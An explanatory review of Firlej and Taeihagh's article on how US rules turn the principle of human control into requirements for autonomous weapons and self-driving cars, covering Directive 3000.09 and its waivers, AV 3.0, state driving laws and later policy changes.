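# Firlej and Taeihagh's "Regulating human control over autonomous systems"

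## What did Firlej and Taeihagh ask, and how did they study it?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task with little or no human input while it runs. Governments have worried most about weapons that pick their own targets and cars that drive themselves, and a common response is that humans must stay in control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), by Mikołaj Firlej and Araz Taeihagh, is an academic article about what happens to that principle when US officials have to turn it into rules.

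Firlej was at Oxford's Faculty of Law and Taeihagh was at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore when they wrote the article. *Regulation & Governance* accepted it on 17 June 2020, and a preprint appeared on arXiv that July. People cite it under both 2020 and 2021 because the journal printed it in its 2021 volume, on pages 1071 to 1091. The same volume carries a broader piece by Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett (2021), *Assessing the regulatory challenges of emerging disruptive technologies*. Firlej stayed with the military half of the subject and wrote his Oxford doctorate on the US Department of Defense's emerging standards for autonomous and AI-assisted weapons, according to a profile by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

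Firlej and Taeihagh treat human control as a public policy, the principle that people should exercise some significant level of judgment or control over autonomous systems. Few people would disagree with that principle, but it is so general that it is hard to apply. A weapons engineer needs to know whether to build an override switch, and a carmaker whether someone with a licence has to sit in the car. Firlej and Taeihagh therefore ask what human control means in detail, and look for the answer in rules.

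Firlej and Taeihagh chose defence and transport because official attitudes to human control in the two fields are opposite. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires commanders and operators to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. AV 3.0, the Department of Transportation's voluntary 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, drops the assumption that a driver is human. From this comparison, they developed a typology that separates direct control over a machine while it runs from indirect control that people build in beforehand.

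### Why they set "autonomy" aside

Firlej and Taeihagh think "autonomy" is too vague a term for regulators to define and then use to decide which machines their rules cover. People disagree about what autonomy is even in humans, and it is unclear whether the human notion applies to machines at all. Engineers and defence analysts often distinguish automatic machines, which respond mechanically to an input, from automated ones, which follow more complex rules, and reserve "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. But many real machines fall between these categories. The car industry's scale of automation goes up to Level 5 and the engineer Thomas Sheridan's has ten levels, but neither has an obvious level at which autonomy begins.

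One way to measure a machine's autonomy is by how much it relies on people as it observes, orients, decides and acts. John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot, devised this "OODA loop" to explain why some pilots won dogfights. Firlej and Taeihagh rely here on Marra and McNeil's *Understanding "The Loop"* (2013), which illustrates it with a man who finds a boulder in his path. He looks at the boulder and the ground around it (observe). He works out that it is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, but that there is space on the left (orient). He chooses to go left (decide), and he walks (act). A machine has to go through the same steps, and a person can do any of them for it.

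A machine's autonomy depends on how often it needs its operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how far it makes its own operational decisions. A machine can score high on one of these and low on another, and its scores can change from one step of the loop to the next, so a single grade of autonomy leaves out most of this variation.

Firlej and Taeihagh would rather ask what the human is doing than keep arguing about the line between automation and autonomy. Marra and McNeil concluded from the same material that the line was vital, and that policymakers should learn the engineers' vocabulary to draw it properly.

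Firlej and Taeihagh's most useful example is the SGR-1 (also called the SGR-A1), a sentry gun that Samsung built for the South Korean side of the demilitarised zone. They take the analysis from the weapons researcher Heather Roff, who split a weapon into four functions in a 2015 Duck of Minerva blog post, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. The gun's targeting is autonomous because heat and motion detectors pick out a person without help. Its navigation and mobility are not, but only because the gun stands on a fixed mount. By their account, its trigger isn't autonomous either, which means that a human has to give the order to fire.

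A precision-guided munition is nearly the reverse. It moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but people choose the target by entering coordinates or marking it with a laser. Counting functions alone would make the munition the more autonomous weapon, even though the sentry gun is the one that searches for people.

Whether the gun can fire without a human command is less certain than Firlej and Taeihagh suggest. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, said that it cannot, but also cited an engineering journal that said it has an automatic mode. Velez-Green reviewed the conflicting reports in *The South Korean Sentry* (2015). The head of the Samsung team that built the gun said in 2007 that a human *should* make the ultimate decision about shooting, which implies that the robot could. In 2010 a company spokesman denied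 that the robots could fire automatically. Velez-Green concluded that outsiders cannot be sure whether they can.

If the automatic mode does exist, Firlej and Taeihagh have made a small factual error, but their example becomes stronger, because a setting would determine whether a human or the machine fires the same gun. An inspector couldn't tell which from any label on the hardware.

Firlej and Taeihagh still need the word "autonomous" to say which machines they are studying, just as the Department of Defense needs it to say which weapons its directive covers. But they drop the idea that rules should depend on how autonomous a machine is.

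### In, on and out of the loop

To describe the human's position, Firlej and Taeihagh use three phrases that were already common in the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch had defined them in nearly the same words in 2012, and Marra and McNeil identify "the loop" as Boyd's. Outside weapons, they come to this:

- With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a person's command. A power drill turns only while someone squeezes the trigger.
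- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can step in and override it. Cruise control holds a car's speed, and the driver can brake at any moment.
- With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. An airbag inflates within a fraction of a second of a crash, and no passenger could stop it.

Firlej and Taeihagh are not quite consistent about "in the loop". When they discuss weapons, it means that the machine selects targets and delivers force only with a human command. In their typology, it means constant physical control, as when a person drives a car. A sentry gun that scans by itself and then waits for a soldier to press a button before firing has a human in the loop by the weapons definition, but not by the typology's, because nobody is in constant physical control of it.

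The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is also blurry, because an override is only useful if there is time to use it. Human Rights Watch quoted the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who said that operators of C-RAM, a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, have about half a second to overrule it, and that few are willing to. The organisation therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if a human could technically intervene but supervised it too little to make a difference.

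Official US terms classify these weapons in yet another way. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a briefing on the directive that the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" matches a weapon with a human on the loop, while its "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with and without a supervisor.

### "Meaningful human control"

Firlej and Taeihagh call the November 2012 directive "arguably" the first official reference to human control, but there seems to have been a slightly earlier one. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published two days before the directive, quotes a Department of Defense promise that decisions over the use of force "will be retained under human control".

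The longer phrase, "meaningful human control", came from campaigners. The British NGO Article 36 set it out in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a critique of UK policy. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the pledge but said it was not enough. Some human will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

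The group wanted meaningful control over *individual attacks* and listed minimum conditions for it. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why each target was proposed and the likely effects of the weapon there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

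The phrase then came into wide use without a settled definition. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what humans were supposed to control. Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes (2016), traced the idea to two premises in their briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The other is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, isn't meaningfully in control. They explained that the rest of the concept's meaning had been left open so that people could discuss it and agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) were blunter about this lack of content, as their title, *Filling the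 Empty Box*, suggests.

Firlej and Taeihagh never use the phrase "meaningful human control" in their article. They cite Article 36 once, in an endnote, as context for a US statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They cite neither Roff and Moyes nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account of the idea. Their closest wording is in the conclusion, where they identify "at least two meaningful types of human control", direct and indirect. "Meaningful" there seems to mean only that the types are worth telling apart, and it doesn't set a minimum level of control.

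Firlej and Taeihagh's distance from the phrase "meaningful human control" makes sense given their question. Campaigners use the phrase to say how much control people ought to have, whereas Firlej and Taeihagh want to know what officials have asked for. Keeping their distance leaves them without a worked-out standard for judging when an official requirement is too weak. They also miss support for their own approach. Amoroso and Tamburrini had praised the phrase because it lets negotiators avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins, which is more or less why Firlej and Taeihagh study human control.

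### From policy to rules

Firlej and Taeihagh describe their method as a study of operationalization, the step in which agencies turn a general policy into specific rules. They distinguish it from implementation, which is what officials then do to carry out the policy. If a city decides that swimming pools must be safe for children, writing a rule that every pool needs a fence of a certain height is operationalization, and sending out inspectors is implementation. Whether fewer children drown is a separate question about outcomes.

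They work from the top down, starting with the main policy document and then reading the more detailed rules. Critics of this approach say it overestimates how clearly central policymakers set goals and how firmly they control what happens lower down. Firlej and Taeihagh reply that these criticisms come from studies of implementation, while they only want to know how government understands human control. They argue that evidence about practice is not decisive for that question.

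For weapons, they start with Directive 3000.09, then cover its enclosures, an Army targeting manual, the Pentagon's process for defining and approving new capabilities, studies by the Defense Science Board (a Pentagon advisory body) and the US rules for legal review of new weapons. For cars, they start with AV 3.0, then cover legislation and executive orders in selected states, because states write most of the specific rules. They give no rule for selecting the states. They say they cover 2012 to 2018. The directive and the first state efforts they count date from 2012, and AV 3.0 dates from 2018. A few of the background strategy papers are from 2010 and 2011.

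The top-down picture fits weapons much better than cars. The Department of Defense wrote both the directive and most of the rules that give it content. AV 3.0, by contrast, is voluntary guidance, and it came out in 2018, after several of the laws on cars. Firlej and Taeihagh's notes date the District of Columbia's act to 2012, Florida's to 2016, and those of Connecticut, Tennessee and North Carolina to 2017, so lawmakers there can't have been putting AV 3.0 into practice. Their laws are still good evidence of what they thought human control required, but they look more like independent answers to the same problem than applications of a federal policy.

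Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledge that they relied on public documents. The US military classifies some of its rules of engagement, the directives on when and how its forces may use force. These classified rules may contain instructions about what a human operator has to do that are missing from the published ones.

Reading rules also can't show what operators do with them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems already in service, found that human control had become effectively meaningless in some situations. Someone who read only the rules for such a system would still see an operator with a veto and record a human on the loop. Firlej and Taeihagh suggest research on how people respond to operational rules as a next step. They don't try to find out whether one rule works better than another, and reading statutes couldn't show, for instance, whether a safety driver behind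 the wheel prevents more crashes than a remote operator watching several cars.

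## What human control do US rules on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though some officers have believed that it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong". As Lawfare, a US site on national security law, has explained, the directive sets out which weapons need an extra layer of review. It doesn't ban any type of weapon.

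Which weapons those are depends mostly on who picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), to give the directive its formal title, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets with no more input from a human operator after somebody has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Three kinds of weapon can go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

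- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack, as long as they don't select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment

Anything else needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon calls this the senior review.

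Firlej and Taeihagh find two requirements for human control in the directive. A weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended or, failing that, stop or request more human input before continuing. They call the second requirement the "finger on the button" and treat it as direct control during the fighting, while they treat the first as control that people design into the weapon beforehand.

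The nickname is a little misleading, because the clause requires the weapon itself to stop, though Firlej and Taeihagh describe it as letting a human operator override the weapon. A drone sent out to hunt enemy radars for thirty minutes would satisfy the clause by shutting itself down at minute thirty, even if nobody could have recalled it at minute ten. The closest thing to a general off switch is in another line, which requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The directive leaves open whether those procedures have to work during an attack. Its category of autonomous weapons also includes some that have no supervisor.

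### Why "judgment" and not "control"?

The directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

The US also explained why it prefers "judgment" to "control" in a 2018 paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh quote. The US argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still press the button by reflex each time the weapon recommends a strike. That operator would be exercising "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The US added that automation can carry out a human judgment. A commander who studies an area, decides what may be hit there and then launches a weapon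 that keeps to those limits has arguably judged more carefully than the operator who strikes by reflex.

Roff and Moyes had used a similar example to argue that people need *more* than nominal control. Both sides are right about the person pressing the button, but the US argument is incomplete. It shows that hands-on control isn't enough for good judgment, but not whether good judgment is possible without it.

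The argument also fits awkwardly with the directive's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and present them to an operator, as long as a human selects the targets. A weapon whose operator presses the button by reflex therefore counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review. It must still meet the general requirement on human judgment, but the two under secretaries and the Chairman don't have to check that it does.

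Firlej and Taeihagh are slightly careless with the words "control" and "judgment". They write that the US doesn't explicitly refer to human control in the directive. That is true of the policy statement, but the 2012 glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if "human control is retained" over the choice of targets. In their conclusion they make the opposite mistake and put "appropriate level of human control" in quotation marks, although the directive's phrase has "human judgment", which they quote correctly elsewhere. The misquotation matters a little because the US had explained to other governments why it didn't want "control" there.

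### Weapons A and B

Firlej and Taeihagh compare two imaginary weapons to show why an override may not amount to control. With both, a human helps define what the weapon should look for, and the weapon then chooses the specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A after that, so the human is out of the loop. Weapon B's operator can veto its choice, but only for a very short time.

On paper the answer is yes, since B has a human on the loop. But suppose the operator has two seconds to veto an attack and needs five to check the camera image. B will then attack everything A would have, unless the operator vetoes without checking. The problem isn't only hypothetical, since C-RAM operators reportedly get half a second to veto.

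Firlej and Taeihagh then describe a harder version of the case, in which weapon B is fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon and, in the confusion, starts to engage targets outside the original selection. The enemy's weapon will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent. If the operator halts B, the enemy's weapon may win, but if B continues, it may destroy things that nobody chose to attack. More time would help the operator see this dilemma but wouldn't settle which legal, ethical and technical considerations should decide it. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that operators need guidelines on when to override a weapon, but they found no specific ones in the rules they read.

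The public rules contain no guidance on when to veto, but that is weak evidence that operators have none. The directive requires the military services to write doctrine and procedures for these weapons and to certify that operators have been trained in them. Such guidance would naturally be in those documents, weapon by weapon, or in the classified rules of engagement.

Firlej and Taeihagh also doubt that an operator's experience would make up for missing guidance. They cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey's 2016 chapter *Staying in the loop* for the finding that people often over- or underestimate what a machine can do. They also cite Sharkey, along with a 2004 conference paper by Cummings, on "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong. A full minute would give Weapon B's operator time to check the image properly, but an operator who trusts the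 machine too much may still not check it.

Firlej and Taeihagh's evidence on loss of skill is *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which Haslbeck and Hoermann argue that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine motor skills. The comparison with weapons is loose, because vetoing an attack takes hardly any manual skill. An operator is more likely to lose the ability to tell a bad target from a good one, and a study of hand-flying is little evidence of that. It does support the general worry that people get worse at tasks they hand over to machines and then have to take back in an emergency.

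### Legal review and testing

Control-by-design is supposed to earn trust. Soldiers will rely on a weapon only if they expect it to behave predictably, and most of them will never know how it works inside. Firlej and Taeihagh identify legal review and technical testing as two procedures meant to justify that trust.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons. The US never joined the protocol, but it has reviewed its own weapons since 1974. The reviewing lawyers ask three questions:

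1. Does a specific treaty or a rule of customary law prohibit the weapon?
2. Is it of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering in its intended use?
3. Is it inherently indiscriminate in its intended use?

The lawyers can approve the weapon, restrict its use, or list corrections it needs to pass. Their conditions can go into training and the rules of engagement.

None of the three questions is about human control. A reviewer could make human supervision a condition of approval, for example because a weapon confuses civilians with soldiers in towns, but the questions don't require it. They concern the weapon's nature and intended use, so a weapon that passes can still carry out an unlawful attack in a particular situation. Firlej and Taeihagh thought it particularly unlikely, given the technology of the time, that autonomous weapons could judge proportionality, which means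 weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack.

In 2012, the Department of Defense required two kinds of technical testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Verification and validation check that the hardware and software match their specification and do what people need. Test and evaluation puts the whole weapon through realistic trials. After the initial operational tests, any change to the system requires more testing. Engineers have to confirm that the change hasn't damaged critical safety features, identify any new operating states and test each of them.

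Firlej and Taeihagh argue that nobody can exhaustively test software that learns. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible input combinations, which is a problem for ordinary software too. A program with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion combinations. A computer running a thousand tests a second could try them all in 12 days, but with 60 inputs it would need more than 36 million years. A weapon's camera supplies far more than 60 inputs, so testers can only try a sample.

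Learning adds another problem because a weapon may change after it passes its tests. The directive's retesting rule works well if changes arrive in batches, like software updates, but a weapon that adjusts itself after every mission would need retesting each time. Firlej and Taeihagh don't distinguish such weapons from those whose software learns in the laboratory and then stays fixed. Fixed software is still hard to test, but the results continue to apply to the weapon in use.

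Pentagon publications support their concern. The 2013–2038 roadmap for unmanned systems described existing test ranges as adequate for systems with "very limited autonomous capabilities". In 2016 the Defense Science Board called current testing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Until then, people had made up for much of what testing missed by watching machines and correcting them. Autonomous weapons receive less of that supervision, and their software is harder to test.

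### The waiver

Firlej and Taeihagh's most important finding about weapons is that the Pentagon can waive many of these requirements. Senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. On Firlej and Taeihagh's reading, a waiver can remove both the testing requirements and the requirement that a human trigger the weapon, leaving legal review as the only binding design requirement.

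The 2012 text supports a narrower version of this. The waiver covers "the requirements outlined in section 1" of an enclosure, except legal review. That section contains the checklists for the senior review. Before development, the reviewing officials must ensure, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stop or request input when it should, and that there are plans for testing. Before fielding, they must ensure that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions.

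But the directive's general policy also includes the requirements on judgment and testing, and the testing rules have their own enclosure. The waiver clause mentions neither the policy nor the enclosure. The general policy applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that never need a senior review, so it can't depend on the review checklists. The Pentagon's director of operational testing also keeps a duty to evaluate the weapons under that office's oversight. On the most natural reading, a waiver leaves the rules on judgment and testing in place and excuses the senior officials from making sure that a weapon meets them.

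This gap is still serious because the weapons that need senior review are the ones that most worry the Pentagon, and the services have the most reason to cut testing short in an emergency. Shorter testing would also weaken legal review, because lawyers rely on test results to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate. Firlej and Taeihagh point to the Defense Science Board's advice that rapid acquisition should use proven technology, which rules out most self-learning weapons. The narrower reading may offer little protection in practice, since a Deputy Secretary signed the directive and could presumably change the rest of it.

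There is no public evidence that anyone has used the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. As the outlet pointed out, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The Pentagon has been reluctant to clarify this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the department was carrying out the reviews.

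### What has changed since the paper

The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in January 2023. The new directive keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still doesn't define it, but much of the surrounding wording is different.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon acts without further intervention by | "a human operator" | "an operator" |
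| A weapon that can't finish as intended must stop or | "seek additional human operator input" | "obtain additional operator input" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as they should | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Who may request a waiver | Two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman |
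| Waiver clause exempts legal review | Yes | No |

Both versions of the US rules define an operator as a person, so the operator is still human even though the newer definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human". The requirement for operator input became somewhat stricter, because a weapon now has to obtain that input, whereas before it had to seek it. The weapon also has to stay within limits on where it fights, as well as for how long.

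Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver, which is now easier to request. The waiver's wording no longer exempts the legal check within the senior review from being waived. A separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews, so lawyers would examine the weapon anyway. Firlej and Taeihagh's summary, that everything except legal review can be waived, therefore fits the new clause less well than the old one.

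The 2023 version partly addresses the problem of software that learns. It requires monitoring after fielding to catch changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require new tests. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system that misbehaves. The 2023 version also adds an exemption from the senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment that attacks them.

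It also defines the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon, which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. In Tan's example of how this definition could fail, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected. This is close to Weapon A, where a human frames the selection and the machine completes it.

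On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

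A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the Senate's wording became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase just by reissuing its directive.

International rules are further off. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At the treaty's November 2026 review conference, they agreed to work on an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

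## What human control do US rules on self-driving vehicles require?

How much a person has to do in a self-driving car depends on its level of automation. SAE International, which writes technical standards for the car industry, numbers the levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. A Level 3 car drives itself until it signals the driver to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over, but it can usually drive itself only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, rates its system at Level 4, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

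Firlej and Taeihagh study Levels 3 to 5, which AV 3.0 treats separately from human-driven cars. That scope makes sense because at Level 2 the human is plainly still the driver. But they also discuss Level 2 in places. They write that most vehicles with an automated driving system are at Level 2, although "automated driving system" covers only Level 3 and above, and their remarks on drivers who trust autopilots too much are mainly about Level 2 cars.

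### What AV 3.0 did

Broadly, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, and states decide who may drive them. A self-driving system blurs this division because it is equipment that does the driver's job. Federal law stops states from enforcing vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones, but no federal standard covered automated driving, so states wrote their own rules.

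In AV 3.0, the Department of Transportation said it would "no longer assume" that a vehicle would have a human driver, or even a human on board. It planned to adapt the definitions of "driver" and "operator" to include automated systems. It relied on industry best practices, consensus standards and voluntary guidance for safety. It still expected companies to use safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel during road tests, but only as a secondary safeguard that the companies would eventually no longer need.

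Firlej and Taeihagh write that the federal proposals exempt developers from rules requiring a human operator in the vehicle and working controls such as a steering wheel. This overstates the proposals' effect, because they were a statement of intent, and voluntary guidance can't exempt anyone from binding rules. Many binding vehicle standards were still written for vehicles with a human driver. The law firm Baker Donelson reports in its briefing *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, first exempted a passenger robotaxi without manual controls for commercial use in July 2026.

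### Four kinds of state law

Firlej and Taeihagh sort the states by whether they require a human driver and where that person has to be.

| What the state required | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|
| Silent on whether there must be a driver | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Montana |
| A licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and a manual override | Illinois, Connecticut, Washington, D.C. |
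| Remote human control, with no driver in the vehicle | California |
| No human driver in the vehicle | Florida, Arizona, Michigan, Tennessee, Georgia |

Some states don't fit neatly into the table's groups. Tennessee doesn't require a driver in the vehicle, but Firlej and Taeihagh write that it does require the "operator" to have a driving licence. They also write that California requires steering wheels and brake pedals unless NHTSA grants a waiver, and later that carmakers there can already operate cars without them.

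California doesn't fit into one group, because its rules depend on how far a company has got with testing. It issued rules for tests with a driver in 2014 and added rules for driverless cars in 2018. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and six have permits to test without one.

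States that didn't require a driver imposed other conditions, typically that the car be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if something went wrong, which usually means coming to a safe stop. Stopping safely can be difficult. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped at first, but then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

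Tennessee and California also required equipment that reports crashes automatically and a recorder that saves data from just before a crash. Cars had to be able to obey traffic laws. Florida, California and Nevada required companies to get a permit, but Arizona didn't.

Firlej and Taeihagh also note that the states required neither an independent safety assessment nor a "vision test" to check that a car could recognise pedestrians and traffic signs. They add that US law didn't require carmakers to follow ISO 26262, the international safety standard for conventional cars. That standard would have helped only partly. It covers hardware and software failures, but not a system that works as intended and is still dangerous because its engineers overlooked something.

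### "Hands on the wheel"

Firlej and Taeihagh use "hands on the wheel" to mean a person's ability to take over the driving. The laws in Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. depend on this ability, but none specifies which tasks the driver must perform or under what conditions. It was also unclear how a car should prompt its driver to take over. A driver who has done nothing for an hour has to look up, work out what is wrong and respond, perhaps within a few seconds.

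A safety driver can fail as a backup, as happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing a modified Volvo at night with an operator in the driver's seat when the car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Firlej and Taeihagh cite an earlier fatal Tesla crash but don't discuss this one, although it falls within the period they cover.

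The car's sensors had picked her up about six seconds before impact, according to preliminary findings reported by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. At 43 miles an hour, the car had nearly 380 feet left, which was probably enough to brake and avoid killing her. But the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and its predictions of where she would go changed. It recognised that a bicycle was moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact (according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*), too late to brake safely.

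Investigators found that nothing in the self-driving system had malfunctioned (Connecticut Public, 2018), but its design did not account for jaywalkers. ISO 26262 doesn't cover that kind of design flaw.

The operator was supposed to catch such mistakes, but the system wasn't designed to alert her. She told investigators she had been monitoring its interface, but Tempe police concluded she had been watching *The Voice*, a television talent show. On either account, she wasn't watching the road. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes.

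A law like Connecticut's would have put a person in the same seat, with the same steering wheel, and also required them to be ready to take over. But people who supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention tend to stop paying attention. This crash is weak evidence of how often safety drivers fail, since the news rarely covers cases in which they brake in time. It does show that a person in the driver's seat with a working override may not be in control.

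### Control by "ethical code"

People can also exercise control by deciding in advance what a car should do when it can't avoid a crash. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it can hit two pedestrians or swerve and hit one. A consequentialist programmer would have it swerve, because that causes less harm. A deontologist might program it not to steer toward someone who wasn't in danger.

Firlej and Taeihagh call such choices control by "ethical code" and found almost no regulation of them. AV 3.0 recommended extra software assessments for when a crash is imminent, but it didn't specify how a car should behave if the crash was unavoidable. Developers had no ethical guidelines specific to self-driving cars either.

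California's new rules don't seem to fill this gap. They require a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Express Terms* (2026), a marked-up draft, lists topics the safety case must cover, from cybersecurity to operational safety, but ethical choices in unavoidable crashes are not among them.

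The gap may matter less than it seems. Uber's software never reached an ethical choice, because it didn't recognise that a pedestrian was in front of the car.

### Did California copy the Pentagon's approach?

Firlej and Taeihagh found no state that requires cars to be designed to allow for human judgment, a requirement Directive 3000.09 sets for weapons. States want cars to be safe, and they treat a human driver mainly as a backup until the technology matures.

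The difference is reasonable. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, few people will mind that a human doesn't decide when to brake, but many would object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if it chose accurately.

Firlej and Taeihagh think California came closest to the weapons policy. They say its 2018 rules required companies to link driverless cars to remote operators, who would each monitor several cars and take over if needed. The rules thus required both a reliable design and a human override as a last resort.

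The 2018 rules seem to have required less than that. They required a communication link, but the California State Assembly describes it as a way to report the car's location and status and to let the remote operator and passengers talk. Under the old definition, which is still legible in the California DMV draft, a remote operator is a licensed person who monitors the car, can communicate with its occupants, and "may also have the ability" to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition. On that wording, a company could comply without giving the remote operator an override, the part of California's rules that most resembled a "finger on the button".

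### Federal policy in 2026

NHTSA still has no performance standard for automated driving. On 30 July 2026, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for one (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). It is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA expects to develop the first standards by the end of the Trump administration.

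NHTSA is revising the standards that assume a human driver, such as those on mirrors, windscreen wipers and brakes. A proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending at the end of July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Until these changes take effect, companies that leave out the driver's controls may need an exemption.

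Zoox, which Amazon owns, received an exemption that month for a robotaxi with no steering wheel. NHTSA's notice (2026) exempts it from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 of the vehicles a year, but it needs state and local approval to charge for rides.

NHTSA's exemption allows Zoox to remove the driver's seat, but it comes with more human oversight than AV 3.0 called for. Trained remote assistants, based in the United States, have to be available at all times. Baker Donelson also describes a "kill switch" condition that lets NHTSA order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

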